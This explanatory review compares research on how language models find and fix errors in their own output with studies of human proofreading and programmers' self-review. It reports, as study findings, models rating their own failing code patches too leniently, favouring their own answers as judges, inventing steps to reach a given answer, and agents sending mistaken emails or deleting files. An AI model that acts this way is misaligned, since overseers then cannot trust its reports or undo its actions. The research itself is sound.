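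A correction can therefore be used to find the error. PRO similarly rewrites each suspect step to see whether the problem goes away. But the correction has to be right. Qwen2.5 72B Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the student's first error in place and then added made-up steps to reach the reference answer it had been given. Only about 70 percent of its rewritten solutions were correct, compared with more than 93 percent for most of the other models, and on grade-school problems it located errors no better than a random guess (18.3 percent).

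Qwen and the other models could solve many of these problems themselves, but having solved a problem was a poor predictor of whether a model could locate the error in someone else's attempt. This fits the 2023 result that locating errors is a separate skill. It also means that a good answer from a fresh attempt may not help the reviewer find what was wrong with the old one.

These figures are limited evidence that fixing comes first, because the models corrected the solutions with a reference that gave them the answer and a valid way to reach it. In ordinary self-review, the model would have to work out the correct version itself. Where it can't, the comparison will point to the wrong place or to nothing.

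### Repairs without a diagnosis

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the steps of self-correction separately on 500 of the more complex grade-school problems, using three older models. The models did not simply repair the errors they recognized and leave the rest alone, as they would if finding errors were the only obstacle. The table covers only the answers each model got wrong.

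| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a location hint | Repaired over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as incorrect. When asked in a separate prompt to check its work and correct any errors, it fixed 43. It had labeled at least 28 of those 43 as correct, so it presumably fixed them by solving the problems again, without finding the errors in its old answers.

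GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern, recognizing 81.5 percent of its wrong answers and repairing about a quarter. The recognition rate may overstate its ability to find errors, because Li tested recognition only on wrong answers and so did not count false alarms.

The location hints came from the models' own guesses. According to Li's summary, they hurt all three models, but in the table DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, a change too small to mean much with 30 errors. For the other two models, the hints cut repairs by about half. A hint that points to a sound step can lead the model to change that step. The experiment therefore shows that a bad location can be worse than none, but it doesn't show how much a good one would help.

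Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained a small detector, TokenHD, that gives every word fragment in a solution a probability of being wrong. Then they told GPT-4o mini which problems it had got wrong on a standard mathematics test and gave it up to three attempts to fix each solution. The true error locations came from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3.

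| Location given | Repaired at the first attempt | Repaired within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraph | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect words, marked by TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True location | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Giving the model the error's true location increased first-attempt repairs by about 70 percent. After three attempts, most of that advantage had gone and four out of five answers were still wrong, so knowing the location mainly saved this model time.

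In another experiment in the same paper, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten new solutions to each problem it had got wrong. The most common answer was right 25.8 percent of the time, more often than repair with the true error location, and at least one of the ten was right 56.4 percent of the time. The comparison is uneven because repair had only three attempts, but the result suggests that the model could solve many of these problems and that seeing its old solution may have held it back.

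### Writing in steps that can be undone

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, changed how the model writes in the first place. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, so that its solution is already a numbered list when the review begins. The review is a loop:

1. A verifier judges whether the final answer is right, and the loop stops if it is.
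2. The model reads its numbered steps and names the first wrong one.
3. A program deletes that step and everything after it.
4. The model continues from the steps that remain, and the loop starts again, up to ten times.

This resembles the backtracking in the 2023 experiment, except that the model has to locate the error itself. Samanta and colleagues tested it on eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. With an oracle verifier, an answer key that reveals only whether the answer is right, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points. Thought-ICS corrected 34 percent more wrong answers than a version that presented the same text without numbered steps and had the model quote the faulty passage.

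Much of that advantage seems to come from having step numbers to cite. Without them, 26.9 percent of attempts to locate an error gave no location the program could use, compared with 0.8 percent with them. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a point after the first error 25 percent of the time with numbered steps and 30 percent of the time without them.

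Restarting from a point after the first error leaves that error in place. Restarts from before the first error reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept it. Difficulty may explain some of that ratio, since an error that is easy to find is probably easy to fix too. The oracle also accounts for much of the improvement. On a multiple-choice science test, Llama 8B's score rose from 21 to 67 percent, but some of that gain may come from eliminating wrong options, as in the multiple-choice test by Huang and colleagues.

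Without an oracle, the model has to judge its own answers, and most of the gain disappears. In the version that also gave the model its own criticisms for the next attempt, six of the eight models' scores changed by −0.4 to +3.9 points. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models gained 15.9 and 22.2 points, and they were also the best at detecting errors. The larger one flagged 85 percent of its wrong answers and accepted 96 percent of its right ones, while Llama 70B and Qwen 32B flagged fewer than half of their wrong answers.

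Once an answer was identified as wrong, locating the error added little for the GPT-OSS models. Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, came within about two points of Thought-ICS for both models, a difference that could be chance. For Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, Thought-ICS scored 3.7 points higher than Self-Refine. Samanta and colleagues switched off the GPT-OSS models' private reasoning for the first answer, which took about 500 tokens, and the models then used more than 10,000 tokens per problem on verification. Some of the large GPT-OSS gains may therefore come from reasoning about the problem at length for the first time.

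### The size of the gap in late 2026

The gap between finding and fixing errors is still wide in small models. Theron asked four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state, after each step, how confident they were that the solution was on track. At the step containing the first error, their average confidence was still between 95 and 99.9 percent. Theron then replaced the stated confidence at that step with either 10 or 95 percent and let the model continue. The 10 percent figure raised the share of solutions that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The models could often repair an error once the confidence stated at that step was low, but they almost never reported low confidence there themselves. Inserting 10 percent after a correct step lowered the share of right answers by up to 22.8 points. Theron used only problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a repair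 was always possible and the gap probably looks larger than it would on an ordinary mix of problems.

The strongest models now have little difficulty finding errors on short mathematics problems, especially when they have a correct solution to compare with. They still have considerable difficulty in science and logic, and in long agent runs the best models miss the first error about a third of the time or more. None of these experiments gave a frontier model the true location of an error and counted the repairs, so how often these models could fix errors they were shown is unknown. The results for GPT-4o mini are a reason not to assume that rate would be high.

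Some errors in agent runs can't be repaired. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can redo a line of mathematics, but an agent that has sent a mistaken email or deleted an essential file often can't undo the action. Finding the first error afterwards may help the developer improve the agent, but the user benefits only if a reviewer finds the error before the agent acts.

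## Whether people overlook their own errors

The advice that programmers should not check their own programs is older than Fagan's inspections. An early version appears in Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), which argues that programmers who see a program as an extension of themselves will try to prove it right and will overlook errors that are "monstrous to another eye". The computer scientist Alex Groce, who admires the book, calls it exploratory and says Weinberg often supports his opinions with anecdotes and informal experiments. Glenford Myers made the advice a rule in *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, which tells programmers to avoid testing their own programs, just as writers should avoid proofreading their own work.

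### Attachment, misunderstanding and overfamiliarity

Weinberg thought people overlook their own errors because they are attached to their work. Myers agreed that programmers don't really want to find errors in what they have made. He added that they find it hard to switch from building a program to trying to break it, and may fear what a boss or client will say about the errors.

Myers also argued that a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. Suppose the shop in the notebook example takes a quarter off the notebooks only, but the person working out the bill thinks the discount covers delivery too. That person takes a quarter off the total of 53 and gets 39.75 instead of 41. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct.

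Authors may also miss errors because they are overfamiliar with the text. They know what it is supposed to say, so they may read what they meant instead of what they wrote. Myers mentions overfamiliarity together with attachment, but the two are different, since an author who is eager to find errors could still be overfamiliar with the text.

The three causes call for different remedies. A break might cure overfamiliarity but wouldn't correct a misunderstanding. Myers recommends writing down the expected result before running a test, so that the tester doesn't mistake a plausible wrong answer for a right one. This helps against wishful reading, but an author who has misread the specification will write down the wrong expected result. Another reader could help in all three cases if they don't share the misunderstanding.

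Myers limited his rule to finding errors. He thought the original programmer was the best person to correct an error once someone had found it, and Fagan divided the work the same way.

### Essays proofread by their authors

The psychologists Daneman and Stainton tested the effect of authorship on proofreading in 1993. Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, describes how they did it. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. The researchers planted errors in the essays, such as "student like" for "student life", and told the students that they had done so. Twenty minutes after writing, the students proofread one of three things:

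- their own essay
- another student's essay that they had never seen
- another student's essay that they had just read three times in a version without errors

Students who already knew another person's essay found the most errors, 7 percent more than students reading one for the first time. Authors found the fewest in their own essays, 20 percent fewer than the students who knew another person's essay. If first-time readers had found 100 errors, readers who knew the essay would have found 107 and authors about 86.

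Familiarity is therefore not harmful in itself, and earlier experiments had shown that it can help. Levy found in 1983 that people detected about 10 percent more typing errors in passages they had read beforehand, and Levy and Begin's *Proofreading familiar text* (1984) confirmed that people proofread familiar passages faster and more accurately. A reader who already understands a passage can pay more attention to the individual words. Later work by Levy and colleagues found the same benefit for real words in the wrong place, such as "sale" for "sail", so the readers were not just scanning for odd strings of letters.

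Daneman and Stainton concluded that authors knew their essays too well. They suggested that an author reads an occasional word as a reminder and fills in the rest from memory. In a second experiment, they had students wait two weeks before proofreading. Authors then found errors just as accurately as students reading a familiar essay by someone else. Because the authors were still reading their own work, their poor result after 20 minutes can be explained by a memory of the text that fades over two weeks, but not by authorship alone.

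The experiments say little about attachment, because the researchers had planted the errors. A student who found one had no reason to be embarrassed.

### Burgoyne's eye-tracking experiments

Burgoyne repeated the comparison, using an eye tracker to record where readers looked and for how long, and did not find that people were worse at spotting errors in their own writing. The study tested 163 people in two experiments, 100 of them in the second. In the first experiment, which closely followed Daneman and Stainton's, students found slightly more errors in their own essays than in other people's.

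One possible explanation was that these authors did not know their essays well enough to be overfamiliar with them. To test this, Burgoyne had half the students in the second experiment study the essay before proofreading it. Within each condition, half the students read their own essay and half read someone else's, which made four groups of 25. Each essay contained 20 planted errors.

Studying seemed to hurt authors and help other readers, as Daneman and Stainton's account predicts. Authors found 81 percent of errors in function words, such as "of" and "and", without studying and 78 percent after studying. Readers of someone else's essay found 83 percent without studying and 86 percent after studying. None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all types of error, authors who had studied did 0.57 standard deviations worse than other readers who had studied, a moderate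 difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

The eye movements gave somewhat better support. Authors who had studied their own essays paused on the text 707 times on average and finished in 163 seconds. Readers who had studied someone else's essay paused 857 times and took 197 seconds. Both differences were significant and fit the idea that authors skip words they expect to see.

However, it isn't clear that studying made the authors much more familiar with their essays. On a memory test, authors scored 9.76 after studying and 9.63 without studying, both close to the maximum. Burgoyne thought the test might have been too easy to show a difference. Or authors may already know a freshly written essay almost perfectly, in which case the first experiment should have shown the effect too.

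Combining the comparisons from both experiments, Burgoyne estimated that authors were worse by 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a disadvantage of 0.58 to an advantage of 0.35. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take 4,298 participants. The interval includes a moderate disadvantage, so the study doesn't refute Daneman and Stainton, but their result came from smaller samples and now looks less secure. A large disadvantage that appears whenever people read their own work seems unlikely.

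Other differences between readers predicted performance better. In the first experiment, students who scored higher on tests of abstract problem solving tended to find more errors, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Students who looked at more places in the text also found more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.27 across the experiments. Time spent reading showed a similar but less consistent link. Neither reading comprehension scores nor answers to a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking significantly predicted performance. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a reader's ability and care may matter more than whether they wrote the text.

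In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay they had written and in a stranger's essay, and they missed it less often in their own. Looking for a letter is a much narrower task than looking for errors, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that writers generally don't see the words in front of them when they read their own text.

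### Programmers reviewing their own work

Programmers find many of their own errors. In *Software Testing as a Social Science*, Kaner (2004) called it a myth that they can't. He used an estimate that programmers make 150 errors per 100 lines of code. Delivered code contains 0.5 to 5 errors per 100 lines, so programmers and their tools apparently remove 96.7 to 99.7 percent of the errors.

This calculation is very rough because it counts errors caught by compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, as removed by the programmer, and perhaps some caught by colleagues too. A high removal rate also doesn't rule out that programmers are blind to some of their own errors. If a programmer removes 145 of 150 errors, the last five may be ones that the programmer can't see but a colleague would notice. Kaner thought that independent testers should concentrate on errors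 in programmers' blind spots.

Better records come from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log when they made and removed each error they find. They review their own design before writing code, and their own code before compiling it. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, analyzed the logs of 92 engineers who took the course between 2005 and 2010. They used only the last three of the eight exercises, because by then the engineers had learned the whole method. The table shows the stage at which the engineers found the errors they had made while designing and while coding.

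| Stage | Design errors found | Coding errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | 53.4% | – |
| Writing the code | 9.6% | – |
| Code review | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Compiling | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Unit test | 25.7% | 21.4% |

Unit tests, which check small parts of a program, also miss errors, so the true recall of the reviews was lower. Vallespir and Nichols therefore recalculated the figures on the assumption that the tests caught half of the errors that reached them. For every 100 known design errors, another 25.7 would then have remained hidden, and the recall of design review would be

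53.4 ÷ 125.7 = 42.5 percent.

The same calculation gives a recall of 51.1 percent for code review. They also cite an industry estimate that unit tests catch only about 30 percent of errors. If that estimate is right, recall falls to about 33 percent for design review and 41 percent for code review.

Even by these lower figures, authors found a third or more of their errors by rereading their own work with a checklist. Fagan's inspections at Aetna found 82 percent of known errors, counted in a similar way, but the programs were different and several people read each one, so we can't attribute the difference to authors overlooking their own errors. Vallespir and Nichols had no reviews of the same work by other readers to compare.

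In the logs, engineers spent much more time finding errors than fixing them. In design reviews, correcting a design error and checking the correction took an average of 5.3 minutes, but the total review time was 41.8 minutes per error removed. In code reviews, coding errors took 1.9 minutes to correct and design errors took 4.2, while the total review time was 27.7 minutes per error. The averages come from slightly different groups of engineers, so the proportions are approximate, but engineers apparently spent well over four-fifths of the time reading.

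When a test fails, the programmer knows that something is wrong but still has to locate the cause. In a review, the reader usually detects and locates the error at the same time. Finding and fixing a design error during unit testing took 23 minutes on average, and a coding error took 14.4. These figures don't show that reviewing takes less time overall. When all the time spent at each stage is counted, unit testing took 38.9 minutes per error, slightly less than design review. The errors that survived until testing were also different from those caught in review, and may have been harder to deal with.

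Vallespir and Nichols advise programmers to wait between an hour and a day before reviewing their own work, because those who start sooner may see what they expect to see and those who wait longer may forget what they meant. Daneman and Stainton's essay experiments don't settle whether this interval is right, because they tested only delays of 20 minutes and two weeks. Authors who still remember what they meant have an advantage over other readers, who may have to guess.

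### Slips and misconceptions

The essay experiments tested slips, where the author knows what the text should say and only has to notice that it says something else. Burgoyne avoided errors such as swapping "their" and "there" because people often confuse those words. A student who doesn't know the difference can read the sentence carefully and still see nothing wrong. Excluding such errors made the experiment a cleaner test of reading, but it left out the kind that an author is least able to find.

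Planting the errors had a similar effect. Burgoyne compares the task to checking a copy editor's changes to one's own work. An author who wrote "student life" may notice "student like" because it conflicts with what they remember writing, but the person who believes that the discount covers delivery has no such memory to conflict with 39.75. Results for planted errors could therefore overstate how well authors find their own errors.

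The programmers' logs contain real errors, but they probably undercount misunderstandings. The same engineer designed, reviewed, coded and tested each program, often with only the minimum tests the exercise required. If the engineer misread the exercise and no test exposed the mistake, the log didn't include it. About a quarter of the known design errors remained at unit testing, compared with about a fifth of the coding errors. This might mean that people have more trouble finding errors in their own thinking than slips in writing it down. But design errors may be harder for any reader to find, and they also passed through more stages before testing.

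This evidence does not support a flat rule against checking one's own work. Overfamiliarity may hinder authors soon after writing, although the effect is uncertain, and authors who review their work systematically remove many errors. The stronger argument for using another reader is Myers's point about misunderstanding, which neither the essay experiments nor the logs tested directly. A proper test would use authors' own errors, give the same work to equally skilled readers, and count slips and misconceptions separately. Part of this test is easier to run with a language model, because researchers can present the same text as the model's own work in one session and as someone else's in another.

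## Whether models overlook their own errors

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts came from the user, a tool or the model itself. Researchers can therefore present the same error, word for word, as either the user's or the model's own. In such experiments, many models corrected an error in a user's message but left the same error uncorrected when it was marked as their own. The difference was usually much smaller in models trained to reason at length. Most of the experiments used planted errors, so it is less clear how far this difference explains why models overlook the errors they really make.

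### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested how 14 open models, answering without extended reasoning, handled the same error in their own turn and in the user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. When Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's own turn and let it continue, the model ended its turn without comment. When Tsui put the same sentence after the question in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2.

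The test has three levels of difficulty:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as the letter that comes after A
- 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions, into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error
- 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with errors that a language model had really made

The table shows how often, on average, the 14 models reached the right final answer. The middle column shows results for a third version, described below.

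| Level | Error in own output | Error in own output, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade school | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On the grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 1.9 percent of the errors in its own output and 65.2 percent of those in the user's message. Its blind spot was 1 − 1.9 ÷ 65.2, or 97.1 percent. A model that recovered equally often in both cases would have a blind spot of 0. The average blind spot across all models and levels was 64.5 percent.

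Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large when the gap is small. On the harder problems, the same model scored 2.0 and 18.1 percent, a difference of 16 points but a blind spot of 88.9 percent. Many of the gaps were also large in absolute terms. Tsui also used traces from BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues' dataset. On the shuffled objects problems, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6 percent of the time when the faulty trace was in the user's message and 9.6 percent when it was in its own output. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent.

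Tsui did not ask the models to check anything in either version. When the user states a wrong answer, the model still has to reply, but when the model has just stated it, the task is already finished. The two versions therefore differ in what the model has to do next as well as in who seems to have made the error, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. The students in the proofreading experiments, by contrast, knew their essays contained errors and were looking for them.

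### "Wait" and the training data

In the third version, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong output and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, from 64.5 to about 7. On the trivial questions, the models did slightly better this way than when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words indicates where the error is or what the right answer would be, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors.

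Every solution in Tsui's test is wrong, however, so the experiment could not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, and the prompt's value in ordinary use depends on that. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered yes-or-no questions and then read a blunter prompt, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for all nine. GPT-4o abandoned 11.3 percent of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 58.8 percent. The researchers also found that the prompt had much the same effect inside Llama 3 8B as "You are wrong." "Wait" is milder and may do less damage.

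Tsui took the effect of "Wait" as a sign that the models had been trained on few examples of self-correction. After training a model on a huge body of general text, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and the people who write or choose these examples prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in several datasets of such examples. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because reasoning examples are much longer and "but" is a common word.

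A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included self-correction, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent on average. More than 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit rather than new mathematics. On the grade-school problems, its recovery from errors in its own output rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, but its recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent. Without that fall, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44 percent instead of 35.

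Models trained for reasoning show the same pattern. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B recovered from 91.6 percent of grade-school errors in its own output and 88.9 percent of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was slightly negative. The 8B version still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions. After an error in its own output, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, averaged 56.7 percent accuracy, and adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2 percent. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8 percent.

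### Errors the models really made

A planted error is usually someone else's mistake written into the model's turn. A model that would never calculate 1 + 1 as 3 is capable of rejecting that answer. Tsui also tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on their own mistakes by putting each wrong answer into the user's message to the model that had written it. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

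The blind-spot formula doesn't work here because the errors were selected as ones the model had left uncorrected, so its accuracy in its own output is zero by definition. Tsui treats the percentages as a minimum for how many of its own errors each model could have caught, though they may also include some lucky second attempts.

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2 percent of the planted grade-school errors when they appeared in the user's message, but from only 9.9 percent of its own errors on ProcessBench, the mathematics test described earlier. Part of the difference is that many ProcessBench problems are harder, but even on the easier part of that test, the figure was only 12.4 percent. For these small models, most real errors seem to be more like misconceptions than slips, and seeing them presented as someone else's doesn't help much. Larger models might do better, but Tsui did not test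 them in this way.

### One wrong claim under different labels

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to the proofreading experiments by asking the model to look for errors in every condition. They prepared each case as follows:

1. A model solved a problem, writing out its thoughts.
2. The researchers inserted a wrong claim as a further thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
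3. The model continued for two turns with no instruction to check. The researchers kept the problem only if the model left the claim uncorrected.
4. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, identify any wrong result explicitly and correct it.

The five conditions differed only in what came just before that instruction:

- nothing, so that the claim appeared only in the model's own thought
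- a user message with "Wait," followed by the claim
- a user message with the claim alone
- a result from a calculator tool, containing the claim
- a system message that presented the claim as a stored memory

In the last four, the claim stayed in the model's thought and a copy appeared under the new label. A program confirmed that the two matched byte for byte. The researchers ran 30 problems in each of 12 settings, which combined nine models with three kinds of problem. The table shows how often the model named the claim as wrong in eight of those settings.

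| Model and problems | Own thought only | User, with "Wait" | User | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17% | 40% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 57% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 60% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 60% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
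| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 67% | 73% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53% | 57% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 77% | 83% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one label made a statistically significant difference in 10 of the 12 settings, and in those 10 the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 points. Picking the best of four labels afterwards somewhat inflates these increases, but the effect remained significant in nine settings after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers had discarded every problem on which the model corrected the claim unprompted, so the rates don't measure how common the failure is.

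The effects were smaller in the reasoning models, which often named the error without help. The gains for gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance, and Qwen3 30B gained only from the memory label. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 of its trials, whatever the label.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a copy of the claim helps simply by showing the model where to look. When they put the second copy in Qwen2.5's own thought as well, the rate rose only from 17 to 23 percent. Putting the copy in plain brackets gave 33 percent, compared with 70 percent for the memory label.

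Another control showed that most of the benefit came from a word that identified the kind of text the model was reading, and little from the system role alone. When the system message called the claim by a nonsense word instead of "memory", the rate was 30 percent, no better than with brackets. With "retrieved", it was 63 percent.

### Naming an error without changing the answer

Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Qwen2.5 72B was the judge in every setting, including when the responses were its own. The researchers also checked whether Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 reached the right final answers in mathematics, and on that measure the effect of the labels disappeared. When the claim appeared only in its own thought, Qwen2.5 named the error in 17 percent of cases but reached the right answer in 77 percent. It had apparently solved the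 problem again without mentioning the wrong claim. The memory label raised the rate of naming the error to 70 percent, but the rate of right answers only to 80 percent.

Llama 3.3 named the error most often under the label that led to its fewest right answers. With the memory label, it named the error in 26 of 30 cases and got 17 answers right. With the tool label, it named the error once and got 26 right. With no new label, it never named the error and got 21 right. None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant for either model. The researchers suggest that a model that explicitly replaces a wrong value sometimes commits to another wrong one.

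Relabelling therefore made these models better at reporting an error, but not at solving the problem, so the rise from 0 to 87 percent is not a rise in accuracy. Reporting is still useful when a person or another program will rely on the intermediate steps, because if a model fixes an error without reporting it, the wrong claim stays in the record.

In a separate test, the position of a wrong claim did affect the answers. The researchers took problems that Qwen2.5 had solved correctly and planted a wrong claim either in its thought or in an external message. The model adopted the claim as its final answer about 83 percent of the time when it was in the thought and at most 3.3 percent of the time when it was in the message. The 83 percent is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where Qwen2.5 usually reached the right answer despite a wrong claim in its thought. Adding a sentence that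 told the model to treat the memory as true without checking raised adoption of external claims from 3.3 to 70 percent.

### Ability, training and labels

Lack of ability can't explain most failures to correct planted errors, because the same models corrected the same errors when they appeared in another position or when the word "Wait" was added. It is still the most likely reason small models missed most of the errors they made themselves, since they missed about nine in ten of those even when the errors appeared in a user's message. Both results can be true because the planted errors were often easier to recognize.

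The improvement in the model trained on 5,306 examples directly supports the training explanation. This shows that training can shrink the gap, but not that a shortage of such examples created it. The examples also taught the model to reason at greater length, which could help by itself.

A label means nothing to a model until training gives it a meaning, so training and labels are not really competing explanations. Tsui found a trace of the label inside two small models by comparing their internal activity when the error was in their own output with their activity when it was in the user's message. Shifting the activity towards the user-message state, without changing the text, raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery on grade-school problems from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, while a random shift of the same size gave 2.8 percent. Accuracy with the error in the user's message was 65.2 percent, so the shift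 closed a little under half the gap. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory in which the blind spot depends on how a model's attention carries an error forward from step to step. If the theory is correct, it explains the mechanism, but training could still determine how strong the effect is.

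The evidence suggests that ordinary training left many models without the habit of challenging their own output, and that labels affect whether they challenge a particular claim. Chen and colleagues go further and call the failure largely an artifact of the labels. Their conclusion fits what they measured, whether models name the error, better than it fits whether models get the answer right.

### Rating and keeping their own work

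Asking for a rating avoids some of these problems, because the model has to judge the work wherever it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches, or proposed code changes, and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, while tests showed which ones worked. GPT-5 rated a working patch above a failing one in 99 percent of pairs when it saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. The figure fell to 92 percent when it rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. This happened mainly because GPT-5 rated failing patches higher in those two cases.

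Unlike most of Tsui's errors, these were the model's own, and the source of the code mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them earlier in the conversation, it still ordered 99 percent of pairs correctly. Tests that insert errors the model didn't make into its turn may therefore understate this leniency. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, and on a related task more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4. Training for reasoning may teach a model to correct itself as it writes without making it judge finished work more strictly.

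Simply telling a model that it had written a piece of insecure code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The models seem to have responded to the conversation they were in rather than to the idea of being the author.

A simpler experiment did find an effect of stated authorship. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and could then change its answer, sometimes after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed 13.1 percent of its answers when it could see them and 32.5 percent when the researchers had hidden them. The effect vanished when the researchers presented the visible answer as another model's. The higher rate of change doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma corrected more errors. It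 also gave too much weight to opposing advice, lowering its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

### Preference for their own answers

Many developers use language models to choose the better of two answers, and the models often favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias. The bias varies widely, and not every model shows it. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38 to +90 percent on one set of questions, where a negative figure means that a model rated its own answers lower than other judges did. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias.

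Much of what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to identify which of two answers is right, and will sometimes choose its own wrong one by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, so that any remaining preference for the wrong answer could not be a preference for the judge's own work.

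On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6 percent chance of winning. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32.7 percent, so only 4.9 points were self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, self-preference made up 22.9 of 43.5 points. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B slightly preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured bias, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

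Self-preference probably does little to explain why a model misses an error in a single piece of work, where there is no second answer to choose. Even when a model reworks a problem and chooses between two answers, both are its own. The bias matters more when a model compares its draft with another model's correction. The experiments that hold the text fixed, such as the one on code patches, are better evidence about how well models find errors.

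### A new session in place of a delay

In Daneman and Stainton's proofreading experiments, writers did as well as other readers after two weeks, presumably because their memory of the text had faded. Waiting doesn't help a model, because its earlier output is still there in full when it returns to the same conversation. Starting a new session removes that text immediately, while relabeling the text keeps it but presents it as coming from another source. Khullar and colleagues recommend a new session for anyone who uses a model to check its own actions, and Song's fresh-session review applies the same idea to software.

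The remedies are similar, but the causes appear to differ. An author who knows a text too well may skip words, as the eye movements in Burgoyne's second experiment suggested, whereas a model processes all the text it is given. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then displayed a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was the correct one it had really given, which showed that it was not just copying its first answer. A model can evidently read its own error and often reject it, but whether it does depends on what the surrounding conversation leads it to do next.

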